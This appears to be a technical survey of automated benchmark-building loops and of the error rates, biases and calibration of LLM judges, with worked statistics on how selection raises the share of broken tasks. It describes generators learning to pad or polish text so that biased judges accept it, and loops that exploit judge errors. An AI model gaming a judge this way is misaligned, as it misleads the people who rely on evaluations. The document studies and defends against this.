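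One of the biology tasks became harder after revision. Laboratories attach short barcodes, called unique molecular identifiers, to molecules before copying and sequencing them, so that they can tell copies of one molecule from different molecules. In the first version of the task, the barcodes had no errors, so a solver could get the right answer by counting the distinct sequences. The revision altered some of the bases to imitate sequencing errors. One original barcode could now appear as several slightly different sequences, and the solver had to work out which ones to merge, partly from how many reads supported each. All three attempts failed because they counted every distinct sequence as a separate barcode.

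Sequencing errors are a real problem in laboratories, so this added difficulty is scientifically relevant. But the same kind of revision can easily make a task unsolvable. The builder knows the true count because it planted the errors, while the solver has only the files. If two equally reasonable merging rules give different counts, the answer key is correct but nobody can work it out from the files. Kim and colleagues anticipated this and instructed the judge not to treat the builder's private knowledge as proof that a solver could find the answer.

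When work on a task ends, the model condenses the task's history into an "experience card", which lists designs that helped, designs to avoid and advice for future concepts. The prompt for later concepts includes up to twelve cards. In materials science, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 66.7% of attempts at tasks written without the cards and 35.0% of attempts at tasks written with them. The share of hard tasks rose from 15.0% to 50.0% with the cards.

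This memory does some of what training would do, but through text instead of weights, and it brings back some of the same risk. If a revision makes a task look hard by breaking it and the judge doesn't detect the flaw, a card can spread the same trick to the next ten concepts.

### What the AutoSciBench results establish

Kim and colleagues tested ten models on the finished benchmarks. The table shows their average accuracy.

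| Field | Human-written tasks | Tasks by Opus 4.8 | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Clinical imaging | no comparable score | 71.1% | 74.5% |

The headline drops of 22.4 and 25.5 percentage points are for tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote. For tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, the drops were 5.7 and 18.1 points. There is no drop to report for clinical imaging, because the human-written benchmark uses a language model to grade open-ended answers, while AutoSciBench uses exact match.

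The biology baseline comes from a public leaderboard, and six of its ten scores used a different or unreported setting for how long the model reasons. That mismatch doesn't explain the drop, because average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 63.9% for the four models with matching settings. The materials comparison is weaker because the generated tasks, though harder, are of a different kind from the human-written ones. The human-written questions are about using a software library, while the generated ones require analyzing data files.

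A model also does relatively worse on tasks chosen because it failed them. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 14 points below Opus 4.8 on the human-written biology tasks, but almost 9 points above it on the ones Opus 4.8 generated. Similarly, GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the human-written biology tasks and above it on the ones Sol generated. The researchers note that newer models do much better than the generators, and they take this as a sign of how quickly a fixed benchmark becomes outdated as models improve. Some of that gap probably comes from selection instead, since the newer models' failures weren't used to choose the tasks.

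The generated benchmarks got higher average quality ratings than the human-written ones in all three fields. The raters were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also wrote the generated tasks. They scored each task from 1 to 5 for verifiability, usefulness and fitness for testing agents. They could open the files but couldn't run code or see the answer key.

The averages hide a drop in verifiability, the score that matters most for soundness. In materials science, it was 4.76 for the human-written questions, 3.49 for Opus 4.8's tasks and 3.93 for Sol's. The generated tasks still had higher averages because they scored much higher on usefulness and fitness, which are close to what the generator's instructions asked for. The verifiability ratings also look unreliable. The human-written biology tasks got only 2.43, although the best model answered 98% of them correctly, which would be very unlikely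 if their answers were unclear. One reason may be that the rubric penalises questions that need material beyond the attached files, and some of those tasks rely on outside databases. The two judges mostly ranked tasks in a similar order, but this isn't evidence that the ratings are accurate if both judges make the same mistakes.

The answer keys had even less independent checking. The agent that built each task also computed its key, then checked it by recomputing it, cross-checking it or reading it off the settings of its own simulation. Kim and colleagues report no human review. The judge did see the key, but its instructions define an unverifiable task as one with several equally good answers or an unclear target. A clear question with a wrong key fits neither. Since no correct attempt can match the key, such a task comes out as verifiable and hard, which is the loop's goal. The judge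 may still detect the error, but the results don't show how often it does.

Exact matching adds to the problem. One materials task asks for the surface area of a porous solid to one decimal place, and the solver has to decide which part of a curve to fit. If the data don't determine that choice, two competent chemists could get slightly different numbers, and at least one would be marked wrong.

The size of the accuracy drop is known but its cause isn't, so none of this shows that many AutoSciBench tasks are broken. Each task costs $22 to $58 with Opus 4.8 and $110 to $114 with Sol, so paying an expert to check a sample of answer keys would add little to the total.

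### ArenaBencher: letting several models choose

A benchmark selected on one model's failures can be unfair to that model. Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *ArenaBencher*, which rewrites an existing benchmark one question at a time and uses several models to choose among the candidate rewrites.

GPT-4o first describes the ability that the original question tests, then writes five new questions with answers. Acting as the judge, it discards any question that has a wrong answer or no longer tests the same ability. Three models from a pool of six small open models attempt the remaining questions, and the system ranks the questions by the models' average loss, a measure of how badly they did. The top three questions become examples in the next prompt. After three rounds, the question with the highest loss replaces the original.

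| Benchmark | Best model before | Best model after | Separability before | Separability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.1% | 58.6% | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.6% | 53.0% | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Harmful Behaviors (safety) | 5.2% | 24.2% | 17.1 | 14.5 |

For the safety benchmark, the percentages are the lowest success rate of harmful prompts across the models, so a higher percentage means worse safety. Separability is the same measure as in AutoBencher.

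All three benchmarks became much harder, but in the default setting they also became worse at separating the models' scores. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe improved separability as one of the system's benefits. They also want failures to be spread evenly across models, which they call fairness. By their formulas, fairness equals 100% minus separability, so no update can improve both.

Using three models for feedback made selection more effective. The best GSM8K score fell to 58.6% when three models gave feedback on each question, but only to 63.7% when one did. But all six models in the results also took turns giving feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new questions would be equally hard for other models.

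ArenaBencher includes a human check of its finished tasks, which AutoSciBench lacks. Three annotators reviewed 100 rewritten GSM8K questions and found 96 correct and solvable, and 95 faithful to the original purpose. Given the sample size, the true share of broken questions could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%. Even at 10%, broken questions would explain less than a third of the best model's 31.5-point drop, so most of the added difficulty in mathematics appears to be real. The annotators didn't review the other two benchmarks.

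In one failure, the judge approved a story problem about distances that nobody could solve. The rewritten version asked the solver to compare a speed with a distance but left out the time. GPT-4o had both written and judged the question. A model that supplies a missing assumption while writing may well supply the same one while judging.

### Fixing the answer before the question

ArenaBencher's generator writes a new answer key with every candidate. *CoDA-Bench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the answer instead. It takes numerical results from data-analysis notebooks published on Kaggle, a data science website, and reruns the code to confirm them. A language model then writes a question for each result. The solver has to find the right files among hundreds of related ones and compute the answer.

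Zhang and colleagues then put the questions through a contest between a task writer and solvers, using a pool of four models. In each round, three models attempt the question and the fourth, acting as the writer, proposes how to revise it. If all three succeed, the writer removes hints. If all three fail, it reads their attempts and looks for missing information or ambiguity to repair. If it finds no defect, the question is rejected as too hard in the pseudocode but goes to human reviewers in the main description. Questions that one or two models solve also go to human reviewers.

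In the worked example, the answer is a list of the five most common TV genres in a Netflix dataset, with counts. The first version of the question told the solver to split a column called "listed_in", and all three models solved it. The next version dropped that instruction, and all three still succeeded. The last version replaced "listed categories" with "assigned genres" and "title counts" with "counts", and one of the three models failed.

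The numbers needed to answer the question never changed, which protects the key from arithmetic mistakes by the writer. Removing hints from the wording makes the solver do more work, but it can also leave two datasets that fit the question equally well. A drop from three successes to two is weak evidence of added difficulty, since each model made only one attempt. The repair instructions also allow the writer to change the key to match a solver's different but defensible answer. That is right for an ambiguous question, but a writer who is too easily persuaded may adopt a solver's mistake as the official answer.

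The contest started with 1,395 questions. The models let through 1,153 of them to human reviewers, who accepted 1,009 and rejected 144, or one in eight. Zhang and colleagues say that the reviewers rejected tasks whose wording had become too general.

In some fields, another model's success can be evidence that a task is sound. In *Generative Adversarial Loops*, Oj, Jain and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in methods that reduce the compute AI models need by approximating some of their computation. Their generator isn't trained either. For long documents, a search revises a program that creates tasks by hiding known information in the text, so the answer is certain to be there. They keep a task only if the full model does well on it and the approximate version does clearly worse. The full model's success shows that the task is solvable, which a judge's verdict can't guarantee. The method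 works only when there is a stronger model to use as a reference, and a benchmark for the most capable models usually has none.

### Revising the scoring along with the task

A revised task may also need new scoring. This is a particular problem for agents that operate desktop software, because the answer is a change in a document or a setting. If a revision adds a requirement but the verifier stays the same, an agent can ignore the requirement and still get full marks.

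*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that revises tasks and their verifiers together. It starts with 100 tasks from OSWorld, an existing benchmark for computer-use agents, and develops each one over four rounds, using records of three agents' attempts to guide the revisions. For every new version, the system keeps, changes or removes each of the old verifier's checks, then adds checks for new requirements.

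Two agents then test the result. One writes the verifier, and the other produces a finished version of the task without access to the verifier. The verifier must fail the starting state and pass the finished one, and each agent reviews the other's work. This process catches checks that pass everything and checks that expect the wrong value, but it misses errors that arise when both agents misread the task in the same way.

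The average score of five agents fell from 60.6 in the first round to 47.5 in the fourth, and the average attempt grew from 27.4 to 39.3 steps. Agents had a limit of 50 steps, so some of the fall may come from running out of steps. Between those rounds, the three agents that guided the revisions lost 13.4 points on average and the other two lost 12.7, so the added difficulty seems to carry over to other agents. However, one of those two, GPT-5.5, also wrote the tasks and verifiers. Only Qwen-3.7-Plus, which lost 13.4 points, was fully held out.

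In 84% of 400 attempts by one agent, human reviewers agreed with the verifiers about whether the agent had succeeded. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, so worsening verifiers are unlikely to have caused the falling scores. But a verifier that disagrees with people about one attempt in six is a poor basis for ranking agents whose scores differ by a few points. The disagreements came mainly from parts of the software's state that the verifier couldn't read or didn't check. Wang and colleagues keep tasks with such gaps and record what is missing, so that difficult software doesn't drop out of the benchmark. An agent can still get full marks on these tasks without meeting every requirement.

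### Selection is still optimisation

ArenaBencher's results suggest that a loop can exploit its judge even when nobody trains the generator. The printed instructions for rewriting GSM8K specify questions of similar difficulty to the original, yet the best model's score fell by more than 30 points. Some of that drop may be because the models had seen the original questions in training. But changing only the number of feedback models changed the scores considerably, so choosing among candidates clearly affects the scores too.

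Selection amplifies the judge's errors in the same way. Suppose a loop writes twenty drafts in each of five rounds, and ten of the hundred are broken so badly that every attempt fails. The judge catches nine of those ten and passes all 90 sound drafts, three of which are so hard that every attempt at them also fails. Only one of the 91 drafts that pass is broken. But if the loop keeps only the tasks that nobody solved, four remain, and one of those is broken. A quarter of the benchmark is then broken, even though the judge caught 90% of the broken drafts.

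In general, let $b$ be the share of drafts that are broken, $f$ the judge's false acceptance rate and $r$ its false rejection rate. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the shares of broken and sound drafts that look hard enough to keep. If the judge's errors are unrelated to how hard a draft looks, the share of broken tasks among those selected is

$$\frac{b f h_b}{b f h_b + (1-b)(1-r) h_s}.$$

In the example, $b$ and $f$ are 0.1, $r$ is 0, $h_b$ is 1 and $h_s$ is 1/30. If the solver improves until it fails only one of the 90 sound drafts, the share of broken tasks rises from a quarter to a half, even though the judge is no worse. Revision can raise the share further when it makes tasks harder by breaking them.

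The loop can also select tasks that the solver failed by chance. A solver that gets a sound task right half the time will fail all three attempts one time in eight. If AutoSciBench revised such a task for ten rounds without making it any harder, there would be a 74% chance that at least one version looked hard. The published figures fit this pattern. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 35.0% of attempts at the materials tasks written with the help of memory, but scored 62.0% on the finished materials benchmark. The lower figure seems to exclude ten early tasks, but that wouldn't explain the whole gap. Even if Opus 4.8 had solved all ten every time, its success rate across all fifty would have been only 48%. Kim and colleagues don't discuss the difference, and there may be other causes. A builder can remove this bias from the reported difficulty by measuring it with new attempts on the selected tasks and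 discarding the attempts used to select them.

### Keep a record of every candidate

A finished benchmark doesn't show how many drafts each task took. For every candidate, including the rejected ones, the builder should therefore log the files and answer key, every solver's answer, the judge's verdict and reasons, and the revision that followed. The log should also include the full prompt and the model versions, since examples and memory cards can pass a flaw from one task to another.

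Each of the systems above keeps part of this record. AutoSciBench stores failed builds along with its concepts, recipes and verdicts. Wang and colleagues can trace each plotted score to a task, an attempt and a verifier, but they leave failed and superseded attempts out of their totals. CoDA-Bench reports counts at each stage, so readers can see that reviewers rejected one in eight of the questions the models had passed.

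With a full log, a builder can have people check accepted tasks from early and late rounds separately. If the share of broken tasks rises with the number of revisions, the loop is finding broken tasks that the judge accepts, and more rounds will make the benchmark worse. Checking some rejected drafts shows whether the judge is also rejecting sound tasks. When someone finds a broken task after release, the builder can use the log to find other tasks that came from the same revision or memory card and check those next.

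## Measuring the judge's errors before the loop starts

In the selection example, a judge that caught 90% of broken drafts still left a benchmark with a quarter of its tasks broken. A builder therefore needs to know the judge's error rates before relying on its verdicts. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because each reward in the loop reinforces a different kind of judge error.

| Who earns the reward | What the reward is for | Judge error that raises it |
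|---|---|---|
| Generator | Solver failures | Rejecting correct answers |
| Generator | Task quality | Accepting broken tasks |
| Solver in training | Correct answers | Accepting wrong answers |

The effect on measured difficulty follows from simple arithmetic. Let $a$ be a solver's true accuracy on a task, and let $f$ and $r$ be the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates for answers. The judge records a failure when it rightly rejects a wrong answer or wrongly rejects a correct one, so the measured failure rate is

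$$m = (1-a)(1-f) + a\,r.$$

If $a$ is 0.6 and both error rates are 0.1, then $m = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$. This is close to the true failure rate of 0.40 because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Even so, six of every 42 recorded failures are correct answers.

The same judge also compresses the range of measured failure rates. A task that the solver always gets right shows a failure rate of 10%, and an impossible one shows 90%. These errors weaken the rule that gives no reward to a task with zero solves. If eight attempts at an impossible task all fail and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that it accepts at least one of them. The task then counts as very hard but solvable, and many of these rewards give their highest values to such tasks.

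Uneven errors are more dangerous than uniform errors with the same average. Suppose a fifth of the tasks have answers that can be worded in many ways, and the judge wrongly rejects 40% of correct answers on those tasks and 2.5% on the rest. The overall false rejection rate is still 10%. With $a$ at 0.6 and $f$ at 0.1, the measured failure rate is 0.60 for the first kind of task and 0.375 for the second. A generator can therefore raise the measured failure rate from 0.375 to 0.60 by changing the answer format, without writing a harder question.

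A builder who knows both rates can recover the true accuracy as $a = (1-f-m)/(1-f-r)$. This correction works for averages over many attempts if the rates were measured on the same kind of task, but it can't identify which verdicts in a set of eight were wrong.

Two judges can have similar overall accuracy but differ in how often they make the error that matters. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used attempts with known outcomes to rewrite a judge's instructions. On simulated customer-service tasks, the new instructions cut the false acceptance rate from 17.3% to 11.5%, while overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't change significantly. The drop came from only three attempts, so the result illustrates the distinction but is weaker as evidence for the method. Quinn and colleagues also argue that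 false acceptance is the worse error, since a false rejection only means trying again. That is reasonable when deploying an agent, but in a loop that rewards solver failures, each false rejection rewards the generator for a task the solver actually completed.

### Where judges make uneven errors

A conditional accuracy profile breaks a judge's accuracy down by the kind of case it faces. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines eight conditions. Four cover content errors: invented facts, reversed logic, overclaiming and missing qualifications. Three test whether the judge stays correct when the style, length or order of the answers changes, and the last tests whether its explanation supports its verdict.

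The judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. GPT-4o wrote most of the test material by expanding a known correct answer into a short explanation and then rewriting it with one planted error. For the length test, it padded the wrong answer to about twice its original length. To pass a robustness test, a judge has to choose correctly in both versions of the comparison, so being consistently wrong doesn't count as robust.

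The table shows four of the seven judges on 245 hard pairs, with the percentage correct under each condition.

| Judge | Invented facts | Missing qualifications | Style | Length | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 61.5 | 77.5 | 70.6 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 32.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 64.1 | 36.7 | 20.4 | 25.2 |

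These are older models, and each pair is in the set because at least one of the seven judges got it wrong, so the scores are low by design. The differences between columns are more informative. Llama handled polished wording fairly well but padding poorly, so long answers are the first concern for a builder using it.

Missing qualifications are a particular concern for task generation, because an omission broke the vague ferry question. On a separate set of 139 pairs, chosen without reference to the judges' mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 76.3%, but scored only 36.7% on omissions. Llama and GPT-4o-mini, two of the weakest judges overall, scored highest on omissions, with 56.7% and 51.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to omissions. But guessing would score 50%, so Llama and GPT-4o-mini may have been guessing. The other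 five judges scored between 33% and 38%, which suggests that they tended to prefer the answer with the qualification missing. With only 30 omission pairs, this is tentative, and the judges were comparing answers, not checking whether a question was complete.

The order in which answers are shown can determine a judge's verdict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models from four older open-weight families compared pairs of answers in both orders, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict half the time, so a rate above 50% means that the judges were partly following position. In a loop that compares each revision with the previous draft, a judge that favors the first position would tend to approve revisions shown first, including those that broke the task. Running both orders and treating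 a reversal as a tie removes this advantage, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

If a judge scores draft tasks and is biased toward long or polished text, the generator will learn to pad its questions with background and technical vocabulary. If the judge scores answers, the same bias may lead it to reject short correct ones, which makes tasks with brief answers look harder than they are. Both effects are inferred from measurements of judges choosing between finished answers, whereas most loops have the judge score one task or one attempt at a time.

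### Preference for familiar text

A judge may also favor text from its own model or a related one. This is difficult to measure because a good model's answers deserve to win more often. Awuni and colleagues found that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families mostly measured answer quality. Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, largely because Qwen wrote better answers. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families received more support from their own judge than from other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

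Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

Hiding which model wrote each answer is unlikely to stop a judge from favoring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that this self-preference persisted after accounting for answer order and for how generous each judge was. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken it.

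Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found across 20 models that greater capability didn't reduce judges' self-preference and could worsen it (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, covered in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI*, 2026).

Some studies find little or no bias toward a judge's own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for the same answers and subtracted whatever judges from other families had in common. The largest remaining preference was 0.028 standard deviations, indistinguishable from chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found no strong tendency for judges to pass their own family's responses. The bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the material, so a builder has to measure it for the judge in use.

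The effect on a benchmark depends on which model the judge resembles. If it resembles the generator, it may pass broken tasks because they read naturally to it. In ArenaBencher, GPT-4o approved an unsolvable distance problem it had written, although one case can't show that self-preference was the reason. If the judge resembles one of the solvers, it can distort the ranking. Suppose two solvers are both right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers from each. If it rejects 5% of correct answers from the solver it resembles and 15% from the other, their measured accuracies are 61% and 55%, a six-point gap between equally good models.

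### CLAIM: a high pass rate from one judge

A judge's pass rate can be very high even when other judges disagree about what should pass. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CLAIM, a system that writes English-language questions for American school grades 1 to 12. The questions are meant for children rather than for testing AI models, but the loop resembles the revision loops above, and the paper reports unusually detailed checks of the judge.

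Each request specifies a grade, a curriculum standard, a difficulty and one of three formats: multiple choice, multiple select (where several options can be right) or fill in the blank. The generator takes the role of a "curriculum architect" and drafts a question. In the same conversation, it then takes the role of a hostile reviewer and corrects the draft. For a fill-in question, the reviewer tries every listed answer in the blank, looks for valid answers missing from the key, and checks whether the surrounding words reveal the answer.

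A commercial judge, separate from all the generators, then scores the question against more than 100 criteria. The weakest dimension limits the overall score, and a question passes if it scores above 0.85. The judge's feedback changes the generator's prompts but not its weights. New prompts include three accepted questions, three rejected questions with the judge's reasons for rejecting them, and up to ten rules drawn from the judge's past corrections. CLAIM had collected 44,844 such rules by the final run.

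In that run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 questions covering 755 standards, and 97.8% passed. The judge had also scored 2,778 questions from the wider project more than once. Its pass-or-fail verdict changed for 6.2% of multiple-choice, 2.6% of multiple-select and 6.6% of fill-in questions. The multiple-choice figure is about seven times the failure rate for that format in the final run, although the repeats came from operational re-runs rather than a random sample.

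Running a judge again can't reveal a bias that it shows every time. Chen and colleagues therefore had three judges from other companies score 390 questions without seeing the original verdicts. They chose 100 questions of each format at random and added 30 of each that the original judge had rejected, because a random sample alone would have contained very few rejected questions. The new judges used a different rubric, under which a question should be rejected only for a defect serious enough to prevent its use. The table shows the percentage of the random questions that each judge accepted.

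| Judge | Multiple choice | Multiple select | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 98.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 96.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The fill-in questions caused most of the disagreement. Among those the original judge had passed, Gemini and GPT-5.1 both rejected 9.9%, compared with 1.0% for multiple choice and none for multiple select. The problem they cited most often was an incomplete answer key, which causes some correct answers to be marked wrong. CLAIM doesn't reward solver failures, but a loop that did would reward questions with this defect.

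Adding rules didn't clearly solve the problem. In an audit of failed grade 12 fill-in questions, stricter rules reduced the number of answer keys that accepted too much from eight to three, but the number with omissions rose from two to four. Each round contained only 10 to 12 failures, so the apparent trade-off may be due to chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

The new judges agreed with the original on 77% to 79% of the 390 questions. Raw agreement is hard to interpret when nearly everything passes. Two unrelated judges who each pass 97.8% of questions at random would agree on

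$$0.978^2 + 0.022^2 \approx 0.957,$$

or 95.7% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance from each judge's pass rate, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two random judges would have a kappa of 0 despite agreeing on 95.7% of questions.

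On the 390 questions, kappa with the original judge was 0.43 for Gemini, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Qwen. After reweighting the sample to match the failure rates in the final run, it was about 0.13 for all three. The new judges didn't agree much better with each other. Kappa was 0.40 between Gemini and GPT-5.1 and about 0.1 for pairs involving Qwen, so the low agreement doesn't show that the original judge was at fault. Because the judges disagree this much, the 97.8% pass rate reflects one judge's standard, and we can't infer a defect rate of 2.2% from it.

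Kappa also depends on how common broken tasks are, which makes it a poor substitute for the two error rates. Take a judge that wrongly passes 10% of broken tasks and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. If half the tasks are broken, its kappa with the truth is 0.80. If 2% are broken, its kappa is 0.24. This effect explains some of the fall in CLAIM's figures, and it makes comparing kappas misleading when samples have different shares of broken tasks.

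Chen and colleagues also tried to train a cheaper copy of the judge. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 verdicts and tested it on 3,593 others, 6.7% of which were failures. The first version agreed with the original judge 93.4% of the time, but always answering "pass" would have scored 93.3%, and the copy caught only 8.3% of the failures. Training it on more failures and on the judge's full reasoning raised the share it caught to 63.1%, but only 15.2% of the questions it rejected were ones the original had failed, and agreement fell to 73.9%. A larger model might do better, but a builder who replaces the judge with a distilled copy has to measure the copy's errors separately.

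The judge's reasons also need checking, because loops reuse them. CLAIM sorted feedback into categories by keyword and used those categories to choose which rules to add to the next prompt. Keyword matching identified weak wrong options as a cause of failure in 90.7% of a sample of failed multiple-choice questions, while GPT-5.1, given the same feedback, did so in 22.0%. The judge often mentioned the options when the problem it identified was something else.

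No students answered these questions, and no human experts scored a sample. Easy and hard questions passed at almost the same rate, 97.9% and 97.4%, but those labels record the difficulty that CLAIM requested. It is unknown whether children find the "hard" questions harder.

### Building a calibration set

Calibration compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on the kind of cases the judge will score in the loop. Before the loop starts, the builder can run the generator and solvers with selection and training switched off, keep everything they produce, and have people label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. A judge that scores both answers and tasks needs two sets of labels, one for whether the answers are correct and one for whether the tasks are sound.

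The cases should come from the loop's own output because a judge's error rate depends on the source of the material. When Li and colleagues used a Claude model instead of GPT-4o to write the flawed answers, judges' scores fell by as much as 40 points, even though the errors were rated equally subtle. A judge's published accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on a particular generator's drafts.

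Human labels have errors too. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons between answers. Agreement should be higher on whether a numerical answer is right, but soundness can be hard to judge. If two people label each task independently and a third settles disagreements, the disagreement rate at least shows how often people find the question unclear.

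Broken tasks that the judge passes are rare, so the sampling needs care. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 drafts and fails 100. People label all 100 failed drafts and a random 100 of the passed ones, and find 80 broken tasks in the first group and three in the second. Pooling the labels gives a false acceptance rate of 3/83, or 3.6%. But only one in nine passed drafts was labeled, so the three represent about 27 broken tasks among the 900, and the correct estimate is 27/107, or 25%. The same correction lowers the false rejection rate from 17% to 2%.

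With only three broken tasks found among the passed drafts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%, which puts the false acceptance rate between about 10% and 49%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to drafts the judge passed. Planting defects in sound tasks produces more broken cases with less effort, but the judge may find planted defects easier to notice than the generator's own.

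The builder should calculate both error rates separately for each answer format, subject and level of difficulty. The problem with fill-in questions did not show in CLAIM's overall figure, and difficulty can matter just as much as format. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) asks judges to pick the right answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer by the same model. It assumes that a model that struggles with a question will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on these pairs. Newer judges do much better, and Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in both orders on 86.8% of them. But a loop that searches for hard tasks is still working where its judge is likely to be weakest, so error rates measured on easy drafts will be too low.

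Deliberately misleading material is even harder to judge. On a version of JudgeBench designed to trigger judges' biases, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores fell by an average of 47.0 points across three conditions, compared with 10.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A generator trained against a judge may learn to produce such material, so the calibration set should include some drafts written to fool the judge.

Repeating the same judgment shows how much of the judge's error is random. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each judge five times on the same answer and criterion and counted how often pairs of verdicts agreed (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*). They also asked for conservative, neutral and permissive verdicts to see which verdicts changed with the strictness of the instructions. A task whose verdict changes under either test is a good candidate for human review.

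Their experiments also show that judges asked for the verdict before the explanation rejected fewer answers that met a criterion, but accepted more that didn't. The reference labels came from a vote among three stronger models, so these error rates measure disagreement with other models, not with people.

A more accurate judge didn't always train better solvers. When GPT-OSS-20B gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, it became less accurate in all four settings, yet solvers trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to finer scores, which leave fewer ties between answers. Benchmark builders should be wary of trading accuracy for finer scores, because wrong verdicts become part of the benchmark's measurement.

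A second judge from another model family can expose biases that repeat runs miss. It should score a sample blind, as in CLAIM. People should then settle the disagreements and check some cases where the judges agree, since both can make the same mistake. If the builder combines several judges, the human labels can help set their weights. In *CAREBench*, a panel weighted by calibration agreed with human labels better than a simple average of the judges did.

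If the builder uses labelled cases to improve the judge's instructions, they need a separate labelled set to measure the result. Otherwise the judge may look better only because its instructions fit the cases used to revise them. The builder should also keep some labelled cases out of the loop to serve as the hidden check while the loop runs.

Calibration goes out of date when the models change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones. In mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across nine combinations of judge and training method. The judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, and a task generator keeps producing new questions. Replacing the generator, a solver or the judge, or changing the judge's prompt, is a reason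 to repeat the measurement. A smaller model from the same family counts as a new judge too. GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o on JudgeBench's knowledge questions but scored 15.4 points lower when it had to be right in both orders of the two answers.

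## Telling hard tasks from broken ones

Keeping only the tasks that a solver fails can greatly raise the share of broken ones, even when few candidates are broken. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates. Fifty have a wrong answer key, and the solver fails all of them. The other 950 are sound, and the solver fails 10% of those. Keeping only the failures leaves 95 sound tasks and 50 broken ones, so the broken share rises from 5% to 34%.

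If a stronger solver fails only 2% of the sound tasks, the loop keeps 19 of them along with the same 50 broken ones, so 72% of the tasks it keeps are broken.

A checker, whether a judge or a program, can lower the share of broken tasks. In the first case, a checker that removes 80% of the broken tasks and 10% of the sound ones leaves 10 broken and about 86 sound, so about 10% are broken, still twice the share among the original candidates. With the stronger solver, the same checker leaves a benchmark that is 37% broken, and it would have to catch 96% of the broken tasks to bring that share down to 10%.

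### Wrong labels among the failures

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on photographs. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images with one label each, and two groups have relabelled it by hand. By the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the set and examined the images they failed. A single classifier failed a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. The share rose to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers failed.

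Few of the remaining images were hard in the intended way. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised. For comparison, Guo ranked the images by the classifiers' confidence in the label, a common way of finding label errors. Among the same number of images with the lowest confidence, 58% had wrong labels. A benchmark builder who keeps only the images that every classifier fails therefore collects wrong labels at about the same rate as a method designed to find them.

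The earlier selection formula has a shorter form here. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that pass the screen, and $f$ the share of all images that pass it, then the share of wrong labels among the images kept is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

With all 66 classifiers, $f$ is 3.8%, so $c$ is about 21%. On the other 79% of mislabelled images, at least one classifier matched the wrong label, possibly because the classifiers had learned the same mistakes from ImageNet's training labels. In the invented example, every solver failed every wrong key. Guo's wrong labels caused failure much less often, but mislabelled images still made up most of those kept, because all 66 classifiers failed together on fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images.

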